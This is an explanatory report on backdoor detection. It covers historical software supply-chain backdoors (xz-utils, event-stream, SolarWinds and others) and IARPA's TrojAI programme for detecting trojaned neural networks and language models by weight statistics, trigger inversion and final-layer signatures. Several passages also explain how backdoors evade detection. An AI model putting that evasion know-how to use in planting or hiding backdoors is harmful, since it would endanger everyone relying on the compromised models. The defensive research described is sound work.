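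*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) reports a test of 14 people who work in machine learning, most of them PhD students. The participants received four files, containing a clean and a backdoored version of the code that defines each of two models for images and text. They had 15 minutes to say which version they preferred for each model and why, and they did not know that security was involved.

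None of the 14 participants raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version for one model, and ten preferred it for the other. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in one of the models, and nobody found the one in the other model. Several marked harmless code as suspicious.

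Briglia and colleagues treat this as qualitative evidence, not a measured detection rate, because the test had so few participants and so little time. The test was easier than real review in one respect, because participants had the right files and didn't have to search a whole project for them.

### When a difference is enough

The participants in this study also had a clean copy of each file, though they didn't know which copy was clean. The planted code made up only 1 to 1.5% of the backdoored file, and a standard comparison tool would have listed it in seconds. But participants had no reason to expect the two versions to be the same, and some cited "apparent feature additions" as a reason for their choice, so they may well have noticed the extra code and taken it for an improvement.

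Malka's comparison is stronger because the two libraries should be identical. An extra 48 kilobytes is suspicious before anyone knows what it does, and whoever finds it can start by investigating where it came from. An update from 5.4.7 to 5.6.0 is supposed to change the library, so GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had to judge whether each change made sense for compression software. Li and colleagues' auditors had to judge an entire project in a similar way.

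Code inspection would therefore have had a good chance of catching the xz-utils backdoor if someone had first built the Debian or Fedora package from both the release tarball and the repository and found that the libraries differed. That difference would have led them to the altered script, and once Freund had found the script, reading it was enough to confirm the backdoor. If Jia Tan had put everything in the repository, reviewers would have had no such difference to start from.

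## How four other planted software backdoors were found

Nobody compared the two builds of xz-utils in time, but an automatic comparison had caught a backdoor in the Linux kernel two decades earlier. That case and three others have good first-hand accounts, so they help us judge whether Freund's discovery was typical. Only one of the four backdoors was found through an unexpected side effect, as the xz-utils backdoor was.

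### Linux, 2003: two copies that didn't match

In 2003 the Linux kernel's main repository was in a system called BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so BitMover, the company that made it, also kept a public copy in an older system, CVS.

Every night, BitMover's computers converted the main repository to CVS, copied the updated files to a public server, and compared checksums of the two sets of files. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and it almost always changes if the file does. On 5 November 2003 the comparison flagged the file exit.c. In *BK2CVS problem*, a thread on the kernel's mailing list, Larry McVoy (2003) described running tests to rule out a fault in the conversion program, then repairing the file the same day.

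McVoy told the list that someone had changed the CVS copy directly, and added, "It's not a big deal". The change log named David Miller, a well-known developer, who denied any involvement. The suspicious entries also lacked a reference that the conversion program adds to every genuine change. A later retelling, Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, describes the missing reference as the first sign, but McVoy himself credited the nightly comparison.

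Another developer asked out of curiosity which lines had changed, and McVoy posted the two lines. They appeared to check for an odd combination of options and then whether the user was root, the administrator with full control of the system. But the second check had one equals sign instead of two, and in the C language a single equals sign sets a value rather than testing it. Any user who supplied that combination of options would have become root.

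Several readers recognised the backdoor within half an hour. "Good eyes, I missed that," McVoy replied to one of them. Another noticed that the author had written the line in a way that stopped the compiler from warning about it. So the comparison worked even though McVoy, who ran it, had looked at the lines and not seen what they did. He had already removed them by then because they shouldn't have been there.

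Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, wrote that the change could not have reached an official release because the people who merged changes didn't use the CVS copy. McVoy was less confident because he thought a CVS user might have unknowingly included it in a patch.

### event-stream, 2018: an unexpected warning

The event-stream package is a small JavaScript toolkit that nearly 4,000 other packages used in 2018. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had stopped using it and handed control to a user called right9ctrl, who had offered to maintain it. According to a timeline by the security company Snyk, *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, on 9 September. That package was harmless until 5 October, when a new version added the malicious code. Anyone who then installed event-stream also got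 the new version of flatmap-stream.

In both the event-stream and xz-utils cases, a volunteer took over from a maintainer with little time for the project, and the published package contained code that wasn't in the readable source. npm, which distributed the event-stream package, reported in *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) that the code read encrypted data from a file disguised as test data. Jia Tan also disguised the larger part of the xz-utils backdoor as test data.

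The target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The hidden code tried to decrypt its data using the description of whatever project had loaded it as the key, and only Copay's description worked. When Copay's developers built their app, the code inserted itself into it and then stole the private keys of users with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

The backdoor did, however, trigger a visible warning about a "deprecated" decryption function, meaning one that programmers should no longer use. On 29 October, Jayden Seric reported that nodemon, a popular programming tool, printed this warning when it started on the latest version of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. He filed it as an ordinary bug.

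Other users in the bug report, *Deprecation warning at start*, saw the same warning, and one posted a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to it. The trace went through event-stream to flatmap-stream. On 20 November a user called FallingSnow followed it to code that looked deliberately disguised, and warned that it was probably an attack. npm removed the package on 26 November, after Copay had released versions containing the malicious code.

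FallingSnow spent most of a day trying to decrypt the hidden data and failed. Another user, maths22, tried the descriptions of many npm packages as keys until "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet" worked. As with xz-utils, people knew there was a backdoor before they knew its trigger. Guessing the trigger was practical here because they could read how the code made its key and had a public list of descriptions to try.

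The warning appeared on computers that had nothing to do with Copay because the code had to try the decryption wherever it ran to find out whether it had reached its target. The attacker could have used a newer function that did the same job without the warning. Snyk thinks the backdoor would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

### SolarWinds, 2020: a second phone

Orion is a SolarWinds program that organisations use to manage their networks. Attackers inserted a backdoor into its official updates. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported evidence from FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, that this began in March 2020.

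*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021), given to two congressional committees, describes how FireEye's staff found the backdoor. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This is common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye checked and found that the employee hadn't registered one, which meant someone else had access to the network.

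More than 100 employees worked on the investigation. On 8 December FireEye announced the break-in, though it still didn't know how the attackers had got in. After exhausting almost every other lead, the investigators examined one of the company's SolarWinds servers and decided to decompile the whole Orion platform into readable code. They found the backdoor, told SolarWinds on 12 December, and published their findings the next day.

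Orion had aroused suspicion months earlier. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a Wired report that the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The server was contacting an unfamiliar system, but the department didn't grasp the significance. On 29 September, Palo Alto Networks, another security company, recorded its own Orion server looking up one of the attackers' internet addresses. Six days later, the company's security software blocked a malicious program that the server had downloaded.

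Both organisations had a clue that pointed more directly at Orion than the phone did. Their experience resembles that of several engineers who saw the early valgrind errors in xz-utils without discovering the backdoor. FireEye had a stronger reason to keep investigating, because it had run out of other explanations and knew that an intruder was in its network.

### PHP, 2021: a false typo fix

PHP is a programming language that many websites run on. On 28 March 2021, someone added malicious code to its source repository in a commit made under the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and labelled as a typo fix. WeLiveSecurity (2021) reported that, according to Nikita Popov, one of PHP's main developers, the developers noticed the commit during a routine review of new commits and immediately reversed it. About twelve hours after the first attempt, the attacker tried again under Popov's name.

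The code would have let an attacker run any command on an affected web server. According to Sophos, it never appeared in an official release.

The PHP team took longer to find out how the attacker had got in. Nikita Popov checked the server's logs after the second attempt, but neither commit appeared in the records where he expected to find them. In *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021), he therefore blamed a break-in to the server itself and announced that the project would move to GitHub. The team later abandoned this theory when other logs showed that the attacker had logged in with passwords, perhaps taken from a leaked user database.

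This is the only one of the five cases, counting xz-utils, in which ordinary code review caught the backdoor. Review was easier here because the malicious code was readable text, unlike Jia Tan's test files. The code was also newly added, in a change presented as a typo fix, which should not add a way to run commands.

### Which signals came from the program

The table sorts the incidents by the sign that started the successful investigation. The times run from the first malicious version or change until someone identified or removed it (for xz-utils, until Freund's public report).

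| Incident | First sign | Kind of signal | Where the sign came from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Two copies had different checksums | Comparison of copies | The altered source file | About a day |
| event-stream, 2018 | A warning about an old function | Side effect | The altered program as it ran | 46 days |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account | Activity after intrusion | The attackers' other actions | About nine months |
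| PHP, 2021 | A suspicious new commit | Review | The altered source code | Hours |
| xz-utils, 2024 | Unexplained processor use | Side effect | The altered program as it ran | 34 days |

Freund's discovery was therefore unusual but not unique. The event-stream case is very similar, including the harmless-looking bug that took patience to investigate.

SolarWinds is the weakest precedent for examining a program or a model by itself. An analyst with only a copy of Orion would not have seen the phone registration, and might have had no reason to spend days decompiling the software. The altered program did produce signals, such as unexpected network traffic, but these didn't lead FireEye to it. The Linux and PHP attackers also left traces outside the code, including false names in the change logs, but the code alone was enough to expose the backdoors.

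People confirmed all five backdoors by reading code, whether the first sign was a mismatched checksum, a strange warning or something else. The code showed that someone had acted on purpose.

The two fastest discoveries, of the Linux and PHP backdoors, came from developers' routine checks. Such checks may well work better than waiting for side effects, but the attackers in these two cases had no right to change the repositories. Jia Tan and right9ctrl had permission to publish, so a check for unauthorised changes would not have stopped them.

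### Why five cases can't give a detection rate

Side effects led to two of these five discoveries, but that doesn't mean that 40% of software backdoors have noticeable side effects, because the table includes only backdoors that were discovered. The table would look the same whether defenders had caught five of five planted backdoors or five of 500.

This selection effect probably makes side effects look more common than they are. A backdoor that slows a server or prints a warning can be caught in an extra way, so it is more likely to be on the list than one that runs quietly. The cases prove that a side effect can expose a backdoor, but they can't be used to judge how safe a program is if it has no odd behaviour.

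Package registries have recorded many more cases, but mostly of a different kind of attack, in which the malicious code acts immediately. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled 66% of them within four hours, according to PyPI (2025). Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, examined the labels on a collection of 16,272 malicious packages. Of those with a recorded activation condition, 99.7% acted when someone downloaded or installed them. Perhaps attackers rarely make their code wait for a special condition, or perhaps code that waits rarely gets caught. The collection can't show which, because it too contains only packages that somebody found.

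An attack in March 2026 on LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models, shows how quickly people can notice malicious code that acts immediately. The malicious version stole passwords and other credentials. FutureSearch (2026) found that it also had a bug, which made each Python process it started launch another until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, confirmed it with help from the AI model Claude, as Willison (2026) describes in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*.

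PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. A side effect again led to the discovery, but the code wasn't a backdoor in the sense used for the other five, since it ran for everyone.

Automatic scanners can look for malicious packages without waiting for a crash. However, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a large comparison of such tools, notes that harmless packages use the same system functions as malicious ones, so a scanner has to determine what the code is for. The paper examines how well the tools classify packages, not how people first noticed real attacks.

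Staging attacks is one way to avoid the selection effect, because investigators then know what there was to find. Tan and colleagues staged seven scenarios based on real incidents, one of which involved a backdoored machine-learning model. They recorded the affected systems with 11 types of monitoring and checked how many of the attackers' steps appeared in each. The best single source contained evidence of fewer than 40% of the expected steps, and combining two well-chosen sources raised that share about 1.6-fold. These figures measure only how much evidence was available. A defender could catch an attack from one step or miss it despite evidence of several, as the Justice Department did with Orion.

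## The TrojAI programme: sorting clean from backdoored models by their weights

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI programme. Like Tan and colleagues, TrojAI staged its attacks, but it did so on neural networks and on a much larger scale. Over about four years, its evaluators trained 19,264 models, planted backdoors in roughly half of them, and asked research teams to identify the backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

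The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it. Some teams ran the models to search for triggers. Others analysed only the weights, and their work makes TrojAI the largest public test of whether a backdoor can be recognised from the weights alone.

### How the contest worked

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task. The first models labelled images. Later ones classified reviews as positive or negative, found objects in photographs, steered simulated agents, recognised malware or generated text.

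For most rounds, the evaluators, led by the US standards institute NIST, divided the models into three sets. They published the training set and said which of its models had backdoors, so the teams could use it as a reference set. They kept the other two sets hidden, using the test set for the official scores and the holdout set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set over many attempts.

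Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. NIST ran it on NIST machines, with no internet access and nobody from the team watching, which stopped researchers from inspecting the hidden models by hand. TrojAI therefore measured how well detectors worked when they applied the same automatic test to every model, whereas Freund investigated a single oddity until he found its cause.

For example, the models in the December 2022 round were small networks of two to seven layers that judged whether a PDF file was malicious. Each network received 135 numbers describing a file, such as its page count. The trigger was a particular combination of some of these values, which the backdoored networks had learned to associate with harmless files. Teams got 120 labelled networks to learn from, and NIST scored their detectors on another 120.

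The first round, in 2020, had a reference set of 1,000 labelled models, and a language-model round in April 2024 had 12. The evaluators reduced the number on purpose, because a real investigator is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples of the right kind.

### From weights to a score

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used the most straightforward form of weight analysis. It has three steps.

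The team first summarised each layer's weights with ordinary statistics. In the toy layer, whose weights are 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.25, the minimum is −1, the maximum is 2 and the mean is about 0.44. The team also measured how spread out and how lopsided the weights are.

The second step is to compute the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs that point in different directions. If the toy layer receives the inputs 1 and 0, it produces 0.5 and 2. Treated as an arrow, this output has length √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06. The inputs 0 and 1 produce −1 and 0.25, an arrow of length about 1.03. No other input of length 1 produces an arrow longer than the first or shorter than the second, so the layer's singular values are about 2.06 and 1.03. In most layers, the directions of greatest and least stretch don't line up with the individual inputs, and software has to find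 them.

In the version of the toy layer with a hidden third input, the extra weight of 50 raises the maximum weight from 2 to 50 and the largest singular value from 2.06 to about 50, changes that are easy to notice. A real backdoor may instead consist of small changes to many weights, so that no single statistic looks odd.

The third step is therefore to train a classifier on the statistics. Each model in the reference set becomes a row of numbers labelled "clean" or "backdoored". A standard method such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns which combinations of numbers go with which label. To check a new model, the investigator computes the same numbers and the classifier turns them into a score.

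Sorting models by their weights doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what a backdoor looks like in them. The investigator may still not know afterwards, because the result is only a score, which doesn't identify the trigger or describe what the backdoor does.

On the PDF round, this method reached an AUC of 0.99 and took about ten minutes to process all the models. It also reached 0.99 on a later round with models that detect malicious Android apps. But its AUC was only 0.75 on an object-detection round and 0.72 on a third malware round, whose models detect malicious network traffic.

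### Why the same network can have different lists of weights

A neuron is one output of a layer, together with the weights that produce it. Reordering the neurons in a layer does not change what the network does, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

The toy layer, for example, passes 0 and 2.5 to the next layer. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 4 and adds the results, which gives (3 × 0) + (4 × 2.5) = 10. If we swap the two neurons, the layer passes on 2.5 and 0 instead. If we also swap the 3 and the 4, the result is (4 × 2.5) + (3 × 0), which is still 10. The two networks will agree on every input, but their weights make different lists:

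- original order: 0.5, −1, 2, 0.25, 3, 4
- neurons swapped: 2, 0.25, 0.5, −1, 4, 3

A layer with only ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does, so the third weight in one network may have nothing to do with the third weight in another, even if the networks do the same job. This is a problem for a detector that looks at particular weights. It doesn't affect ICSI's statistics, because a layer's mean, maximum and singular values stay the same when its neurons are reordered.

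How serious this is depends on where the models came from. Networks that start from different random weights usually have their neurons in different orders. But when developers fine-tune copies of the same published network, the weights tend to change only a little, so the neurons mostly stay in the same order.

One remedy is to sort the weights of each layer from smallest to largest. Both versions of the toy layer then become −1, 0.25, 0.5, 2, and the first position always holds the layer's smallest weight. However, sorting removes the information about which weights belonged to the same neuron.

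A team from SRI International tried to avoid this loss by building a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons in the model being tested. On the PDF round, this detector reached 0.80 using the raw weights, while a related version reached 0.67 using summaries of them. This suggests the summaries left out useful information, though ICSI's simpler statistics still did better than both. The raw-weight version also needed too much memory for most larger models.

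### A detector that only adds up weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes an even simpler method. It treats the model as one long list of weights, usually after subtracting the weights of a reference model and rescaling. It keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models in the reference set. Within those blocks, it keeps the 1,000 individual weights that are most informative on their own. The estimated probability of a backdoor is then

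1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀t₁₀₀₀ + b.

The t's are the chosen weights of the suspect model, and the w's and b are numbers the detector learned from the reference set. The method is called linear because each weight adds to or subtracts from the sum s independently of the others.

In round 11, whose models classified traffic signs, the linear method reached an AUC of 0.99 on the hidden test models. In round 13, whose models detected objects, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Reese and colleagues list seven versions of the method that differ in rescaling and sorting, and none scored above 0.56 in that round.

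The effect of sorting also varied widely. The first four rows below are for models from a separate 2022 competition, which *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes. The other three are for models from TrojAI's round 11.

| Models | Type of network | Images | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 competition | Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 competition | ResNet | Objects, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.0 |
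| 2022 competition | ResNet | Objects, 100 classes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 competition | Vision transformer | Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11 | MobileNet | Street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11 | ResNet | Street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11 | Vision transformer | Street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The competition's organisers trained their models from random starting weights, while TrojAI's evaluators fine-tuned theirs from existing networks. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* suggests that this difference may explain the results. That is plausible because sorting helps when the neurons are out of order but discards useful information about position when they are already lined up.

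These figures are rough because each competition result comes from repeated tests on about 25 models at a time. The losses in round 11 are also hard to reconcile with the official scores for the whole round, where the sorted and unsorted versions both reached 0.99. Clearer evidence that sorting can lower performance comes from a question-answering round, where it reduced the official score from 0.97 to 0.81.

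A more controlled experiment used 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The researchers fixed half a dozen factors that vary in the TrojAI rounds and used two triggers, a checkerboard pattern and a watermark. With sorting, 20 labelled models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. The detector reached an AUC of up to 0.99 when it was trained on models with one trigger and tested on models with the other. In these networks, at least, it seems to have learned something that backdoors have in common, not just the mark of a particular trigger.

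### Searching for the trigger instead

Trigger inversion was the main alternative to weight analysis in TrojAI. It also uses the weights, but only to run the model and calculate how changes in the input affect the output.

Suppose an investigator has some ordinary pictures of stop signs and a model that classifies traffic signs. They add the same small patch of random colours to each picture and calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's output. They then adjust the patch to make a wrong answer, such as "speed limit", more likely, and repeat the process many times. If they end up with a small patch that makes the model classify almost every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the model may have a backdoor. The investigator usually doesn't know which wrong answer the attacker chose, so they may have to repeat the search for every pair of classes.

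In one object-detection round, this took existing tools an average of 50 hours per model, and the time limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds with a tool called ODSCAN, which starts with many candidates and soon concentrates on the promising ones. ODSCAN scored 0.93 in round 13, compared with 0.52 for the linear method.

Text is harder to work with because a word can't be changed by a small amount. PICCOLO, one of Purdue's tools, gets around this by feeding the model a blend of every word in the vocabulary and adjusting the proportions to find which words come to dominate.

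For large language models, the same group searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. Their tool, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible response. In an ordinary model, the next tokens depend heavily on the prompt. A model trained to produce one fixed response tends to continue it with near certainty once it has the first token, whatever the prompt was. The group tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier search methods.

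The table compares the two weight-based methods with the best result Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion. A dash means they give no figure.

| Round | Task of the models | Weight statistics | Linear method | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Malicious PDF files | 0.99 | – | – |
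| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated agent | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Simulated agent, varied settings | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malicious Android apps | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

SRI's detector for the agents in rounds 14 and 16 runs an agent in ordinary situations and measures how sensitive its decisions are to small changes in what it observes. The label "trigger inversion" fits this method only loosely, because the detector doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

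Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. The table partly supports this, but the linear method was clearly better in round 11, and both approaches struggled with network traffic. Weight analysis is also faster, because a trained classifier can check another model with little work, while trigger inversion needs a new search each time.

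Trigger inversion, however, can come closer to proof, because an investigator can put the recovered trigger into new inputs and see whether it works. A weight-based score can't be tested this way, so it is more like the high processor use that Freund first noticed than the build script that confirmed the backdoor.

### Larger models and fewer examples

For a fixed task and type of trigger, ICSI's team found that detection got worse as the models got bigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor in a large network can be spread across many tiny weight changes that add up to a strong effect, whereas a small network needs larger changes to individual weights. A network that is much bigger than its task requires may be especially hard to check, because a backdoor can blend in with the many weights that hardly matter.

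The malware rounds fit this explanation. Based on the total size of each collection, the average PDF model took up about 0.17 megabytes and the average network-traffic model about 61, more than 350 times as much. The AUC was 0.99 in the PDF round and 0.72 in the network-traffic round. But teams had only 48 labelled models for the network-traffic round, compared with 120 for the PDF round. Larger models also give a detector more statistics to consider, so the detector needs more examples to learn which ones matter. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of model size from that of having too few examples.

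Model size alone doesn't determine how hard backdoors are to detect. ICSI achieved an AUC of 0.95 on the question-answering models of round 15 and 0.75 on the object-detection models of round 13, even though the round 15 models were nearly twice as large, averaging about 570 megabytes. The teams had about 120 labelled models in each round. Round 13 was probably harder because its models were more varied. Purdue's researchers point out that it mixed several datasets and network designs, while the earlier object-detection round used one dataset and two designs, which favoured detectors trained on examples.

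Fine-tuned copies of one network have similar weights, so less unrelated variation obscures the traces of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say this made the problem significantly easier, so the evaluators trained models from scratch when they could, but this was too expensive for large networks. Someone who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning and uploads it under a similar name would create an easier case, provided the investigator knows which model they started from.

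### Detectors that learned the round

A detector trained on a reference set of models may memorise those models, or it may rely on a feature that separates clean from backdoored models in one round but has little to do with backdoors in general.

NIST looked for both problems in three early image-classification rounds. To test for the second, it ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two. The best detectors from round 2 worked a little on round 3 and did worse on round 4. One team improved with practice, and the detectors it later built for round 4 did well on rounds 4 and 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Another team's detectors did well on round 4 but poorly on both earlier rounds. All three rounds involved the same basic task, so the differences between them were fairly small compared with what a detector would meet in a public repository.

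One team's detectors also memorised the published models in round 4. Its second, third and fourth submissions did very well on those models and badly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones. Anyone judging the detectors by the published models alone would have chosen the wrong one. In the cases it examined, NIST found no sign that teams had also tuned their detectors to the test set, since results on the holdout were about as good. This makes the official scores more believable as measures of performance within a round.

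Even within a round, detectors did much better on some models than on others. NIST studied this by training a decision tree to predict whether a given detector would judge a model correctly, based on how the model had been trained. In round 10, the better detectors correctly judged 94% of the models trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data), but only 75% of those trained for four or more. In round 11, they correctly judged 87% of the models that distinguished more than 15 types of sign and 76% of those that distinguished fewer.

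A buyer can't easily correct for these differences, because they aren't always in the same direction. In round 4, the models that had needed fewer epochs were the harder ones to judge. Some of the patterns may be accidental, because the evaluators hadn't controlled all of these settings. The settings that NIST studied in that round allowed about 900 million combinations, but it had only roughly 300 models. Still, the results show that a detector with a high average can be much less reliable on some group of models, and the supplier decides how to train the model.

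### Clean models with natural trojans

A network can also learn a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of training pictures in which cows always stand on grass. A classifier may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow, and adding grass to a picture could then change its answer much as a trigger would. They call these weaknesses "natural trojans". Some of the programme's researchers preferred "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone planted the weakness deliberately.

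Natural trojans are a particular problem for trigger inversion because it searches for a small change that reliably produces a wrong answer, and a clean model may well have one. Purdue's team built a filter called Ex-Ray that compares the features a suspicious patch relies on with those that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that makes the model mistake one for the other by changing the nose is probably natural. The team reported that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41%.

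Researchers at Johns Hopkins University looked for clean models that might have such weaknesses by selecting those that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified as backdoored. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean test models in nine of the first 12 rounds. The other three rounds had only one or two each.

In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models had learned from the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in that round. But many models with the same history were classified correctly, and the researchers didn't establish that the misjudged ones had natural trojans. NIST also reports that some of round 5's "clean" models were in fact poisoned, so some of these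 36 verdicts may have been right.

Combining detectors improved the results in two rounds that NIST studied, and combinations drawn from several teams beat those from a single team. The improvement depended on the detectors having different weaknesses, so adding more detectors won't necessarily help if several wrongly flag the same clean model.

### What the perfect scores on language models cover

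Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round without relying on weight statistics. Purdue used BAIT, and SRI searched for sequences that the model seemed to have memorised unusually well.

This round had only 12 hidden models. If half had backdoors, a detector that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models are far too few to show how well a detector would do on thousands.

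The evaluators also included only backdoored models with an attack success rate above 0.95 for every trigger they contained, so the perfect scores apply to backdoors that almost always worked. An attacker might accept a lower rate, for instance if many people use the model and the trigger has many chances to succeed. Reese and colleagues warn that the features detectors look for may be fainter in models with less reliable backdoors.

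Detectors did much worse in a second language-model round in October 2024, which used a different set of models. Every detector in NIST's analysis scored below 0.6 on the 136 hidden models, so methods that had seemed to need no further work in April were now close to guessing.

TrojAI's largest models had nine billion parameters, so the programme provides no direct evidence about bigger ones. The trend within its results isn't encouraging for weight analysis. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex networks. TrojAI's teams did have some success with two narrower approaches, examining only a classifier's final layer and looking at a language model's internal activity as it ran.

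### One backdoored model in 10,000

An alarm means much less when backdoored models are rare, as they presumably are in public repositories.

Suppose that 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Someone who checks a million models with it will get these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 999,900 |
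| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 |
| Passed | 5 | 949,905 |

There are about 526 false alarms for every true one, so a flagged model has a 0.2% chance of having a backdoor. In a TrojAI round with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 95% of the models flagged by the same detector would have a backdoor, although its AUC would be the same.

The detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 clean models to raise only one false alarm for each backdoored model it correctly flags. TrojAI couldn't have shown that any detector was this good, because its largest test sets had about 250 clean models. A detector that raised no false alarms on 250 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of around 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms in a million models.

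About 1 in 190,000 of the models that pass the check has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the check. That rate is low mostly because backdoors are assumed to be rare to begin with, and the improvement from the check depends on real backdoors being as easy to catch as the ones in the test. The weight-analysis teams warn that an attacker who expects this kind of check may try to make the weights look normal.

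One of TrojAI's teams proposes using weight analysis as a quick first check, then running trigger inversion on the models it flags. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain. That list is much more manageable, but it still has about 28 false alarms for each true one. The real ratio could be worse, because a clean model with a natural trojan might fail both checks.

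The same detector is far more useful to someone who already has reason to be suspicious. If an investigator has narrowed the search to a group of models where 1 in 10 has a backdoor, the detector will raise about two true alarms for each false one. Freund was closer to this position, because the earlier valgrind error had made him suspicious of liblzma.

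## Looking for a backdoor in a classifier's final layer

TrojAI's weight-based detectors learned from labelled examples what a backdoored model looks like. Another approach starts from the prediction that a backdoor in an image classifier should show up in its final layer. In principle, an investigator can test this prediction on a single model without a reference set.

### One row of weights per class

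The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The final layer turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Each class has its own row of weights. As in the toy layer, a class's score is the sum of each feature times its weight in that row, but here the layer also adds a constant called the bias. ResNet-18, a common design, has 512 features, so with ten classes its final layer has only 5,120 weights.

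Many backdoors make the network choose one particular class, the target, whenever the trigger appears. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argued that training such a backdoor should raise the average weight in the target's row. For each training picture, the row for class i changes by

η × (yᵢ − pᵢ) × z,

where z is the picture's list of features, yᵢ is 1 if the picture's label is class i and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i, and η is a small step size. The bracket is positive only for the class on the label. Each picture therefore adds some of its features to the row for its own class and subtracts some from every other row. In most image classifiers the features can't be negative, so adding them raises the row's average.

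In a clean network, only pictures of stop signs increase the weights in the stop-sign row. If a backdoor targets "stop sign", the training data also includes pictures of other signs that contain the trigger and are labeled "stop sign". These pictures still have many features of the original signs, so pictures from every class increase the row's weights. The higher average weight is a side effect that is of no use to the attacker, like the slow logins in the xz-utils case.

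### Ten rows and one outlier

Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits, and its rows have these invented average weights, in thousandths:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 12 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 32 | 12 | 15 |

The median is 12. The rows' distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 20, 0 and 3, and the median of these distances, 2, is the typical deviation. The row for digit 7 is 20 away from the median, so its score is 20/2 = 10. The next highest score is 2, for digit 4. If this network has a backdoor, the target is probably 7.

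Fields and colleagues used a slightly different score, Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the two largest averages by the full range. Here that gives (32 − 15)/(32 − 8), or about 0.71. Standard statistical tables supply the cut-off. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

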